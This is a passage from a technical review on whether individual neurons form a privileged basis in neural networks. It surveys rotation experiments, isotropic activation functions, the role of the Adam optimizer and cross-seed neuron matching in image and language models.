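In the autoencoders, isotropic tanh gave a lower reconstruction error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth tested on CIFAR images with standardized pixel values. On standardized MNIST, it did so in every case except a network with 32 neurons and three additional hidden layers, where ordinary tanh was slightly better. Without standardization, the tanh results were mixed. Isotropic leaky ReLU had a much lower error than ordinary leaky ReLU throughout.

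Bird calls these results preliminary and notes that reconstruction may suit isotropic functions particularly well, because it rewards preserving information. Besides differing in symmetry, isotropic tanh compresses most vectors much more strongly than ordinary tanh, which could affect both the error and the shape of the clusters. For example, in a layer of 18 neurons, a vector of length 3 on an axis comes out with length 0.995 under either function. For a vector of the same length on the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), isotropic tanh again gives 0.995, but ordinary tanh gives 2.58.

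Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, trained isotropic classifiers, this time with AdamW. The main purpose was to change a network's width during training. Bird takes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = RΛQᵀ. Because isotropic functions commute with rotations, the neighbouring layers can absorb R and Q, leaving only the diagonal matrix Λ. Each neuron then connects to only one neuron in the next layer, and Bird can remove the weakest connections or add new ones.

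The procedure also shows directly that the neurons are exchangeable. In 20 networks trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, replacing a layer's neurons in this way changed the outputs by about 0.0008 percent on average, which is consistent with rounding error.

Networks that adapted their width while learning digits, clothing and letters together reached 94.2 percent accuracy on digits, 85.4 percent on clothing and 87.3 percent on letters. Fixed-width networks were within 0.2 percentage points of these results. Both groups used isotropic tanh, so the comparison does not show how it affects accuracy relative to an elementwise function. Bird warns that the gains in autoencoders may not carry over to transformers, since researchers developed these larger architectures around elementwise functions.

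### Whether Adam could explain the alignment

Adam cannot explain the alignment in Bird's autoencoders, because Bird trained them with momentum SGD. Together with the experiments on the residual stream, this indicates that an elementwise function can produce special axes without Adam, and that Adam can produce them where no elementwise function acts.

It is unclear how much each contributes to the MLP neurons of a language model. Bird's layers had at most 32 neurons, while language models have thousands per layer and are trained with Adam or Muon. The alignment results also come from one author using closely related code and networks, so replication by another group would be valuable. Bird credits Ganev and colleagues with arriving at isotropic functions independently, but they studied network compression and which functions such networks can approximate.

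### An experiment that crosses the two causes

To separate the effects of the activation function and Adam, a researcher could combine each type of function with each type of optimizer:

| Activation function | SGD with momentum, or Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise, along the neuron axes | Alignment comes from the function | Both causes favour the same axes |
| Elementwise, along rotated axes | Activations follow the function's axes | The two causes compete |
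| Isotropic | Random orientation | Only Adam can cause alignment |

Bird's alignment experiments cover the SGD column. The 2026 work also includes ordinary and isotropic tanh networks trained with AdamW, but it compares the singular values of their weights. Rotating a layer doesn't change its singular values, so this comparison cannot reveal alignment.

The bottom right cell would measure the effect of Adam alone. The middle cell is closer to the practical question because it would show whether activations cluster around the function's axes, the stored coordinates, or directions between the two. The effects of Adam and the activation function may not simply add up. If Adam increases alignment by a different amount with an elementwise function than with an isotropic one, no fixed share of the alignment can be attributed to either cause.

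Each cell would need several seeds, with the same seeds used in every cell. The networks should have no normalization gains or other parts that introduce their own axes, and they should be compared at equal loss. For every network, the researcher would compute the same statistics in the stored basis, the activation function's basis and a random basis. Kurtosis would detect concentration on the axes, but the diagonals would need a separate measure.

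Bird's simplest 18-neuron CIFAR autoencoder has about 114,000 parameters, so training even dozens of seeds per cell would be feasible. The experiment would take more compute in a language model, but it would also be more informative, because language models' MLP neurons are the ones researchers most want to interpret.

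## Rotating a trained layer and retraining the rest

Researchers can also test a trained network's axes by rotating one layer's activations by a random orthogonal matrix, freezing that layer and everything before it, and retraining the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, the later layers can work with other axes.

Two groups rotated a trained layer in an image classifier and retrained the rest. One network recovered almost completely, while the other did about as badly as if its early layers had never been trained. The results differ because the groups put the rotation in different places.

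### Where the rotation goes

Let W be a layer's weights, V the weights of the next layer, and Q the rotation. There are three cases:

```
A.  W (frozen)    -> ReLU -> Q    -> V (trainable) -> ...
B.  W (frozen)    -> Q    -> ReLU -> V (trainable) -> ...
C.  W (trainable) -> Q    -> ReLU -> V (trainable) -> ...
```

In case A, the next layer can undo the rotation exactly by using VQᵀ in place of V, because VQᵀQ = V. If V is retrained from random Gaussian weights, VQᵀ is as likely a starting point as V, so by the symmetry argument for SGD, training should work as well on the rotated activations as on the original ones, on average. This is true whether or not the layer's neurons are special.

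In case B, the ReLU acts on mixtures of the original neurons. The symmetries of ReLU imply that no V can undo this mixing for every possible input, but a real network only has to handle the inputs in its data. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a result that takes the data into account. The paper calls a ReLU neuron "used" if the data include inputs on both sides of its zero point and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Suppose an invertible linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's pre-activations into another's, both at some layer and at the next. Then every used neuron in the earlier layer must match a single neuron in the other network, up to scaling.

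A rotated layer differs from the original by a linear map, but its neurons do not match the original ones. So if the original neurons are used, no choice of V can make the next layer's pre-activations equivalent to the old ones in this sense. The theorem does not settle whether several nonlinear layers could together get close enough to restore the accuracy. Answering that requires an experiment.

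Case C is harmless again, because the trainable weights can change from W to QᵀW, which cancels the rotation before it reaches the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues' rotated transformers reached a normal loss for the same reason. Only case B tests whether the later computation depends on the axes.

### Counting interpretable units in AlexNet

The best-known rotation test measured interpretability. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to know whether single units in an image classifier match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They combined several image collections into a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then scored each unit as follows:

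1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds only 0.5 percent of the time.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labeled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labeled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), computed over the whole dataset.
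4. If the highest IoU exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has a detector for. The cutoff of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels meets it. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels they checked in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people.

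Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and multiplied the activations of conv5, which has 256 units, by a random rotation Q. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer concepts. They also applied partial rotations Q^α, ranging from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1, and the number of detected concepts fell as α increased. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Interpretability dropped in both.

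This is good evidence that the native basis is more interpretable than a random one, but not that it is the most interpretable basis. A search for directions might find better detectors than either the neurons or their random mixtures.

Godfrey and colleagues linked the drop to the activation function by repeating the measurement on networks with and without one at the rotated layer. Without an activation function, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units in a modified ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt, and it increased the number in one ResNet layer. This fits the idea that the nonlinearity aligns concepts with neurons. But the networks without the activation function also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so there was less room for the number to fall.

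### Why random directions had looked just as meaningful

Bau and colleagues tested a claim that Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013. At the time, researchers often interpreted a unit by looking at the inputs that activated it most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in a network's last feature layer, and found that the inputs for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the inputs for a single unit. They concluded that the units were not a special basis for extracting meaning.

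The two groups measured different things. The inputs that activate a direction most strongly are a tiny part of the data, and they can look consistent even if the direction also responds more weakly to many other things. For example, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation and found a mixture of units whose top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU for heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

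People are also quick to find patterns. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, raises this objection and cites an experiment in which people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. To judge whether a set of images has a meaningful theme, one should know how often people would see a theme in a random set of the same size. The objection applies equally to claims about single neurons and claims about random directions.

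The two studies also examined different layers. Bau and colleagues used convolutional layers because Network Dissection needs a map of where in the image a unit responds, so their result does not directly refute the claim about the layer that Szegedy and colleagues examined. For conv5, though, a count over the whole dataset is much stronger evidence than an impression from the top images.

### Retraining after the ReLU

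Rotating a layer can reduce its interpretability without reducing the network's accuracy. Bau and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network first applies Qᵀ to the rotated activations, it gives exactly the same outputs as before.

Zhou and colleagues checked that a network could also learn to use a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and froze it up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5 and its ReLU. They gave the three fully connected layers above pool5 new starting weights and retrained them, once with a random rotation at pool5 and once without:

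| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% |
| Retrained without rotation | 51.9% |
| Retrained with rotation | 51.7% |

The version without rotation is an essential control because retraining the top layers improved accuracy by itself. Comparing only the original and rotated networks would have made rotation appear to improve accuracy.

This experiment is an instance of case A, since the first layer that receives the rotated activations is a trainable linear map. We would expect nearly equal accuracies even if the pool5 neurons were extremely special. The result confirms what Zhou and colleagues set out to show, that interpretability is separate from the ability to classify images. It can't show that the network would work equally well with other axes, because the fully connected layers could learn to undo the rotation.

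Normally trained networks can also have similar accuracy but different numbers of interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. This network reached 50.5 percent accuracy on Places205, against about 50.0 percent for the standard version, but had considerably fewer interpretable units. They guess that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. They did not test this, and batch normalization itself treats each unit separately, so the cause remains unclear.

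### Retraining before the ReLU

Brown and colleagues put the rotation before the activation function, as in case B. They started with a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network, that had reached 92 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset after training with SGD. They then worked upward through the network:

1. Multiply the first layer's pre-activations by a random orthogonal matrix.
2. Freeze this rotated layer and retrain all the layers above it on the same images.
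3. Rotate the second layer, freeze the first two, and retrain the rest.
4. Continue in the same way through the remaining layers.

Even after retraining, accuracy fell substantially, and it fell further as the rotations reached later layers. For comparison, Brown and colleagues gave the early layers random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers above. The rotated networks lost about as much accuracy as these networks did.

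The damage could have accumulated over several rotations, since each one acted on a network that had already adapted to the previous ones. A further experiment therefore rotated and froze only one layer at a time. The error still rose significantly, and it rose more for deeper layers.

It may seem surprising that a trained layer could become no more useful than an untrained one, when the rotation preserves all the information in the pre-activations. The weights make this easier to understand. Rotating the pre-activations Wx by O is the same as replacing W with OW, and each row of OW has the form uᵀW, where u is a random unit vector. In a layer with many neurons n, such a vector has nearly Gaussian coordinates, so the weights leading into each rotated neuron are close to a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with covariance

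WᵀW/n.

An untrained layer also has random weights, usually with equal variance in every direction. A rotated layer keeps only the covariance learned in training, which determines the combinations of inputs the layer as a whole responds to most. Rotation removes whatever made individual neurons useful with the ReLU, such as a filter for one particular kind of edge.

This also helps explain why the first few layers were more resistant to rotation. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the early layers of a vision network with random ones reduced accuracy only slightly. If random neurons work nearly as well as trained ones in a layer, randomly rotating that layer cannot do much harm.

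The experiment provides direct evidence that the later layers depend on the axes where the ReLU acts. But it used one small architecture and one dataset, and a failure to recover shows only that SGD did not find a solution. Repeating it with the partial rotations Q^α from Network Dissection would show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops after a small rotation.

### Training towards or away from a network's axes

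In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried a milder intervention than a random rotation. Each network learned its own neurons, but a second loss term, added to the usual classification loss, either rewarded or penalized the alignment of one layer's neurons with those in the same layer of a reference network. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, 100 with the AlexNet architecture and 80 with Myrtle-CNN.

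For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference were more accurate than those trained away from it (p < 10⁻⁴), and the gap was wider for deeper layers. Judging from the statistics, each group had ten networks, so the effect is unlikely to come from a few unusual runs. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as support for the hypothesis that special axes improve performance when a network has nonlinear activation functions. A companion study by Khosla and colleagues lists other possible advantages of such axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

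#### A loss that also changes the features

The alignment measure makes this interpretation uncertain. Srivastava and colleagues used soft matching, which Khosla and Williams designed to compare the responses of single neurons. For two layers of equal size, the correlation version of the score is the average correlation between matched neurons under the best one-to-one matching. For layers of different sizes, the score can split one neuron's weight among several partners.

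A low score can have different causes. Suppose the reference layer has two neurons that carry uncorrelated features with equal variance:

| Compared layer | Soft matching score |
|---|---|
| Same features on the same axes | 1 |
| Same features, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 |
| Two unrelated features | 0 |

A network trained to minimize the score can either rotate the reference's features or abandon them. If those features are useful for classifying images, abandoning them may reduce accuracy even if the axes are irrelevant. A network trained to maximize the score is given detailed information about what a trained network computes, which could speed up learning in a run of only 20 epochs.

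Alignment can help without involving any axes. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match the layers of a guide network according to linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, where X and Y hold the two layers' activations with one row per input. Rotating X to XO leaves CKA unchanged because XOOᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The guidance stopped fully connected networks from immediately overfitting on ImageNet and brought deep convolutional networks without skip connections close to a ResNet's performance. Many of the gains remained when the guide was untrained. These networks were hard to train in the first place, so AlexNet might benefit less on CIFAR-10, but the results show that a benefit from alignment doesn't prove that axes matter.

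The evidence gives less support to the idea that accuracy falls because a network is pushed away from good features. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) penalized a ResNet-34 if a linear regression could predict one of its layers from an already trained network. A regression can undo any rotation, so the new network could avoid the penalty only by learning different features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 94.3 and 94.6 percent, depending on the layer, which is at most 0.4 percentage points below the 94.7 percent for networks without the penalty.

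But that result may not transfer to AlexNet, which has no skip connections, or to such short training runs. Wald and colleagues also found that intermediate layers easily became almost completely dissimilar, while early and late layers stayed more alike. Late layers have less freedom because they have to encode the classes. This could explain why the gap that Srivastava and colleagues found was widest in deep layers, again without assuming that the neuron axes are special.

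#### A control with rotated targets

A third group of networks, trained without an alignment term, would show how much of the gap comes from the reward and how much from the penalty, but not whether either effect depends on the axes.

A better control is to train two groups towards the same reference, but rotate the reference's activations for one of them. Both targets would then contain the same features, with the same distances and angles, and differ only in their axes. If the group with the rotated target were less accurate, the features could not explain the difference. The alignment term should apply to the pre-activations, because a ReLU layer cannot produce the negative values that a rotated target would contain.

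The experiment by Brown and colleagues comes closer to this control. Their rotated layer has the same information and geometry before the ReLU as the original, so a change of features cannot explain the lost accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the axes matter for performance, even though it involved far fewer networks.

Neither experiment rules out sources of special neurons other than activation functions. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used image models to predict brain scans of one person looking at photographs. They refitted the prediction using only the model neurons that contributed most to it, then repeated the procedure in a rotated basis for comparison. In several vision transformers, a small set of neurons predicted the scans better than the same number of random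 directions, even though no activation function acts on the layer outputs they measured. The effect also varied with the training method when the architecture was the same. They suggest that the optimizer may be responsible, which would fit the evidence on Adam and the residual stream.

### Other bases that might work as well

Brown and colleagues compared a trained basis with random ones, which are a poor sample of the alternatives. Suppose two seeds produced equally accurate networks with no neurons in common. Rotating a layer before its ReLU would damage both, because each network's later layers depend on the neurons its own training produced. The same damage would occur if the two networks had identical neurons, so the amount of damage is no evidence of whether training always leads to the same basis.

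The networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained towards a reference have the same limitation. They resemble the reference because the loss rewarded similarity to it, so the resemblance is not evidence that networks would converge on those axes by themselves. A reference from another seed, with different neurons, might have helped just as much.

Brown and colleagues draw the same distinction, concluding that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for good performance. The rotation experiment supports only the first claim. Their evidence for the second comes from comparing the neurons of networks trained from different seeds.

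## Comparing neurons across seeds against a rotated baseline

Researchers match neurons across independently trained networks to test whether training leads different networks to the same basis. The matches are hard to interpret because networks trained on similar data learn related things. Most neurons in one network will therefore correlate to some extent with a neuron in the other, even if both sets of axes are arbitrary. The rotated baseline estimates how much agreement to expect in that case.

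### Matching, rotating and matching again

The test has four steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record one layer from each, as the activation matrices X and Y.
2. On some of the inputs, calculate the correlation between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, and pair the neurons that correlate most strongly.
3. On the remaining inputs, average the correlations of these pairs. This is the native score.
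4. Multiply X by a random rotation matrix Q, pair the units again from scratch, and calculate the rotated score in the same way.

Researchers often rotate gradually, using the partial rotations Q^α from Network Dissection. Any rotation Q divides the space into planes and turns each plane by some angle θ, and Q^α turns the same planes by αθ.

The null hypothesis is that the first network's orientation is random relative to the second's. Training would then be as likely to produce XQ as X, and if s is the score,

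average of s(XQ, Y) = average of s(X, Y).

Under the null hypothesis that neurons are not special directions, the native and rotated scores are equal on average. For a residual stream trained with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, this follows from the earlier proof of random orientation. A native score reliably higher than the rotated baseline is evidence against the null hypothesis. The averages are over training runs, so comparing two networks gives one observation, however many neurons they have.

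#### Two shared features

Suppose both networks have two neurons, which hold independent features a and b with equal variance. Each neuron has a perfect partner, and the native score is 1. Rotating the first network by an angle θ turns its neurons into

a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ.

The first unit still has a correlation of cos θ with a, and the second has the same correlation with b. The score therefore falls from 1 at 0° to 0.92 at 22.5° and 0.71 at 45°. Beyond 45° it rises again, because each unit correlates more strongly with the other feature. At 90° it is back to 1, because the rotation has only swapped the neurons and flipped a sign. Averaged over all angles, the rotated score is 0.90.

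If the second network represented the same features in a randomly rotated basis, the native score would also average 0.90. A researcher who saw only that score might think the neurons agreed very well.

A random rotation has a much stronger effect in a larger layer. With 512 independent features, a rotated unit's highest correlation with any one feature is typically about 0.14. Real neurons are far from independent, so rotated scores are usually higher.

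### Image and sound networks

Khosla and Williams applied the test to image classifiers using their soft matching score. They compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. In an early and a late convolutional layer, the score was highest in the native basis and fell gradually as α increased. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a different architecture, and when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. They concluded that networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes.

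Khosla and colleagues extended this to sound and to the brain in a larger study, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They found that axes agreed between people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. Where the brain data come from fMRI, each axis is a voxel, a small cube of tissue that contains a very large number of neurons.

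Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seed. They took one value per channel, from the centre of the image, and averaged the scores over five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among each network's convolutional layers:

| Network | Native score | Rotated score |
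|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

The difference varied greatly between layers, from 10 to 202 percent in ResNet18, according to Kapoor and colleagues. These percentages must be relative to the rotated score, since a positive score cannot drop by more than 100 percent and stay positive. The native score was therefore about three times the rotated one in one layer and only a tenth higher in another. On CIFAR-100 the differences were smaller, and at least one ResNet50 layer scored slightly higher after rotation.

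Rotation also lowered the mean score by about 15 percent in a pair of ResNet50 networks trained on images without labels, so the result does not depend on class labels.

Vision transformers showed no clear difference between the two bases. Kapoor and colleagues suggest this is because transformers use GELU, which they think leaves more rotational freedom than ReLU. But GELU also rules out rotations that mix neurons, as the derivation of its symmetry group showed. A better explanation may be that they measured the class token's vector, which the transformer uses to make its prediction. This vector is part of the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts. They also trained the transformers for only 25 epochs, so any preference for the native axes could have been absent or too weak to detect.

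### Language models

De Varda and colleagues did find such a preference in language models. They measured the residual stream, so their results concern its coordinates and not the neurons inside MLP layers. This makes the finding more surprising, but we can't infer from it how well MLP neurons agree across seeds.

The researchers tested 12 models from the GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer, so it processes text without attention. They ran each model on 627 sentences and averaged its activations over the tokens of each sentence. They used 60 percent of the sentences to match units and 20 percent for the final score. A unit could have more than one partner, which allowed them to compare models of different widths. Strong negative correlations also counted as matches.

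#### Agreement between models

All comparisons used one Pythia model with 160 million parameters as the reference. The average score was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs.

Only one of these pairs was two seeds of the same model. Its native score, 0.30, was higher than the others', but rotation lowered it by about the same amount. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike overall without making their axes noticeably more alike.

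De Varda and colleagues report two kinds of significance test, and the second is much more convincing. The first checks whether each curve declines over 11 values of α and combines the results into a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. But neighbouring points on a smooth curve are not independent, so the curve can easily fall steadily by chance. When it does, this test gives a p-value of about 1 in 40 million, even if the total drop is tiny. The second test treats each pair of models as one observation and gives p = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 12 pairs. Even this is somewhat optimistic, because all the pairs share the same reference model.

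#### Agreement with brain responses and linguistic features

The same procedure works if Y holds something other than a second network. De Varda and colleagues used fMRI recordings of people reading the 627 sentences, which came from two experiments. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both. All these correlations are low, partly because fMRI is noisy. They used the most reliable voxels, and even those correlated with themselves across sessions at only about 0.09 and 0.13 on average.

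They also replaced Y with properties a person can name, to test whether the axes have interpretable content. Three were yes-or-no labels for whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a noun belongs to a stated category. The others were human ratings of words, such as how strongly a word relates to sight or smell, or how pleasant its meaning is.

| Target | Native minus rotated score | Models with a higher native score | Score of the best rotation |
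|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The grammaticality figures are averages over 12 grammatical phenomena. The native basis did better on average for each phenomenon, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The difference tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules.

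#### How far the native basis is from the best one

The last column in the table comes from a search for the rotation that gives the highest score. De Varda and colleagues started from the native basis and adjusted the rotation by gradient descent, then scored the result on held-out data. For every target and model, the optimized rotation beat the native basis, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

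How to interpret the size of this margin depends on the target. Any direction can be an axis of some rotated basis, so for a single label such as grammaticality, the search amounts to finding the best linear combination of all the units. It would be surprising if one neuron did as well. De Varda and colleagues also found a single rotation that performed almost as well on all the linguistic tasks at once, but this is not very surprising, because the tasks involve 23 labels and ratings and the models have hundreds of axes.

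Another language model is harder to match, since a single rotated basis has to fit hundreds of its units at once. The best rotation still scored far higher than the native basis, so most of what two models share does not lie along their native axes.

For the brain data the margin was smaller. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language-responsive voxels, the scores were:

| Experiment | Random rotation | Native basis | Best rotation |
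|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The native basis is roughly a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. De Varda and colleagues report that Khosla and colleagues found native axes much closer to the best rotation in image networks and the sensory areas of the brain.

#### Readouts that use fewer units

A feature can be spread over several units and still involve fewer units in the native basis than in other bases. To check for this, de Varda and colleagues trained a regularized linear regression to predict each linguistic feature from all the units in a layer. They calculated the kurtosis of the regression weights, which is high if a few units have most of the weight.

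In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than in rotated ones. Unlike the matching scores, this comparison doesn't require a second network. It shows that the axes are special and related to linguistic content, but not that they recur across seeds. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that concentrated readouts could reduce interference between features.

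#### Growth during training

The Pythia suite includes saved copies of its models from many stages of training, so de Varda and colleagues could track the difference between native and rotated scores over time. Here they did compare seeds directly, using two models at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Before training, the difference averaged 0.003, and the confidence interval included zero. By the end of training, at step 143,000, it had grown to 0.014, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.018. It increased at all five model sizes, and most of the growth came after step 30,000.

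In the four larger models, the native and rotated scores both peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. A researcher who tracked only the native score could have concluded that the models' axes were drifting apart, even though their advantage over random axes was slowly growing.

### Evidence against a single basis

Brown and colleagues also compared neurons across seeds, but without a rotated baseline. They wanted to explain why averaging the weights of two image classifiers, after reordering their neurons to match each other, does much less damage in wide networks than in narrow ones. The average of two wide networks often works almost as well as the originals. One possible reason is that wide networks converge on the same neurons.

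To test this, they trained pairs of ResNet20 networks at increasing widths, up to 32 times the normal width, and calculated the average correlation between neurons under the best one-to-one matching. The damage from averaging fell with width, as expected, but the matched correlation hardly changed. It stayed far from 1, the value for networks that are identical up to the order of their neurons.

Averaging two networks without reordering their neurons also did less damage as width increased, and so did averaging a trained network with a random one. Averaging therefore seems to work better in wide networks partly because mixing in another network's weights does less damage there, whatever those weights are.

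Brown and colleagues then compared the trained networks with untrained ones. At every width except the narrowest, the matched correlation was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. The researchers took this as evidence against convergence at the level of neurons.

#### Sharing the early layers

Agreement rose when the two networks shared some layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Sharing two blocks significantly raised the matched correlation in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Sharing blocks also made it easier to join the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of the other.

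The later layers may converge because they receive the same features on the same axes. But both architectures have skip connections, which carry the output of the shared blocks forward unchanged, so some later activations could agree even if the new layers learned nothing similar. Measuring the hidden neurons inside the later blocks would avoid most of this problem. Brown and colleagues tested whether a purely linear residual stream was responsible, by removing the nonlinearities after the skip connections in a ResNet-20. This made little difference, but both versions still had skip connections.

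### Why the baselines disagree

Khosla and Williams and Brown and colleagues both compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, yet one group found that the basis converges and the other that it does not. They used different baselines, and both findings can be true. The following numbers are invented, but they show how:

| Pair of networks | Native score | Rotated score | Difference |
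|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trained | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Training reduced the agreement between neurons across seeds from 0.60 to 0.45. However, a comparison with rotated networks shows that trained neurons agree more than their geometry alone would predict, while untrained neurons do not.

Untrained networks can have high matched correlations if their activations vary along only a few directions. Suppose two networks have 512 neurons each, and every neuron follows a random direction in a space that both networks share. For a typical neuron, the best match in the other network has a correlation of about 0.8 if the space has 10 dimensions, but only about 0.3 if it has 100. A network that learns to distinguish more properties of its inputs will spread its activations over more dimensions, so its matched correlation may fall. A rotation preserves the number of dimensions,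 so the rotated baseline adjusts for this, unlike the untrained one.

The two studies also disagree about untrained networks. Kapoor and colleagues found that these scored consistently lower than trained networks, while Brown and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different architectures, and Brown and colleagues averaged their scores over all layers. The choice of layers could affect the result, because Kapoor and colleagues found that training changed the similarity of the earliest layers very little under a rotation-invariant measure, and sometimes slightly reduced it. Running both analyses on the same networks would settle the disagreement.

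Brown and colleagues' results still support the more cautious reading that training does not lead to one unique basis, even in very wide networks. But their comparison with untrained networks does not show that the orientation is random, and the rotated scores suggest that it isn't.

### Errors that create or exaggerate agreement

#### Choosing the best of many matches

Choosing a neuron's best match from hundreds of candidates inflates the correlation by chance. De Varda and colleagues matched neurons using about 376 sentences. If a neuron were unrelated to all 768 units in another model, its strongest correlation on those sentences would still be around 0.17. The correlation between the same two units would average zero on new sentences, so the score should be computed on held-out inputs.

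A rotated baseline removes some of this inflation but may not remove all of it. Two neurons that are usually quiet and occasionally very active can correlate strongly by chance if their peaks coincide. Rotation mixes such neurons into units with milder extremes, so scores computed on the same data used for matching may favour the native basis even without real agreement. Khosla and Williams do not describe a held-out split in their test, but Kapoor and colleagues and de Varda and colleagues both used one.

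The chance level also depends on the layer's width. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues handled this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) by giving each neuron its own baseline. They took the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the highest correlation it reached when the other model's activations were in a random basis.

Khosla and Williams point out another problem with letting neurons share partners. If a wide network contains copies of two small networks that have nothing in common, every neuron in either small network has a perfect match in the wide one, so the wide network appears identical to both. Their soft matching score requires the wide network's neurons to be matched too, and gives a similarity of 0.5 in this example.

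#### Extreme tokens and coordinates

A single extreme token can make unrelated neurons look alike. Suppose two neurons vary independently over 999 tokens with a standard deviation of 1, but both take the value 100 on the first token. Their correlation over all 1,000 tokens is about 0.91. Because such values tend to occur on a few coordinates in language models, a rotation would disturb these matches and create a difference between the neuron basis and the rotated one.

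De Varda and colleagues found that extreme tokens had inflated their results, so they left out the first token of every sentence, and the last token if it was punctuation or a special token.

Coordinates with large values on ordinary tokens cause a subtler problem because they can lower the rotated score. Suppose one of a layer's 1,280 coordinates has a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have 1. After a random rotation, the large coordinate supplies about 24 percent of an average unit's variance. If it is unrelated to the neurons in the other network, this lowers the unit's correlation with them by about 13 percent. The native score would then be higher than the rotated one even if the other 1,279 coordinates had a random orientation.

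This would still be evidence that the layer has special axes, but not that ordinary neurons recur across seeds. Standardizing each coordinate before the rotation prevents this problem. De Varda and colleagues did standardize the units, but that would not help if they did it only after the rotation. Because the difference is so small (0.27 against 0.25), the test would be worth repeating without the largest coordinates.

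#### Rotating after the activation function

In an MLP or convolutional layer, it also matters whether the rotation comes before or after the activation function. Kapoor and colleagues argue that ReLU explains why their image networks agree on their axes. ReLU's outputs are never negative, and the only orthogonal matrices that keep every non-negative vector non-negative are those that reorder the neurons. Such a matrix can't have negative entries, so two of its rows can be perpendicular only if they are never both nonzero in the same column.

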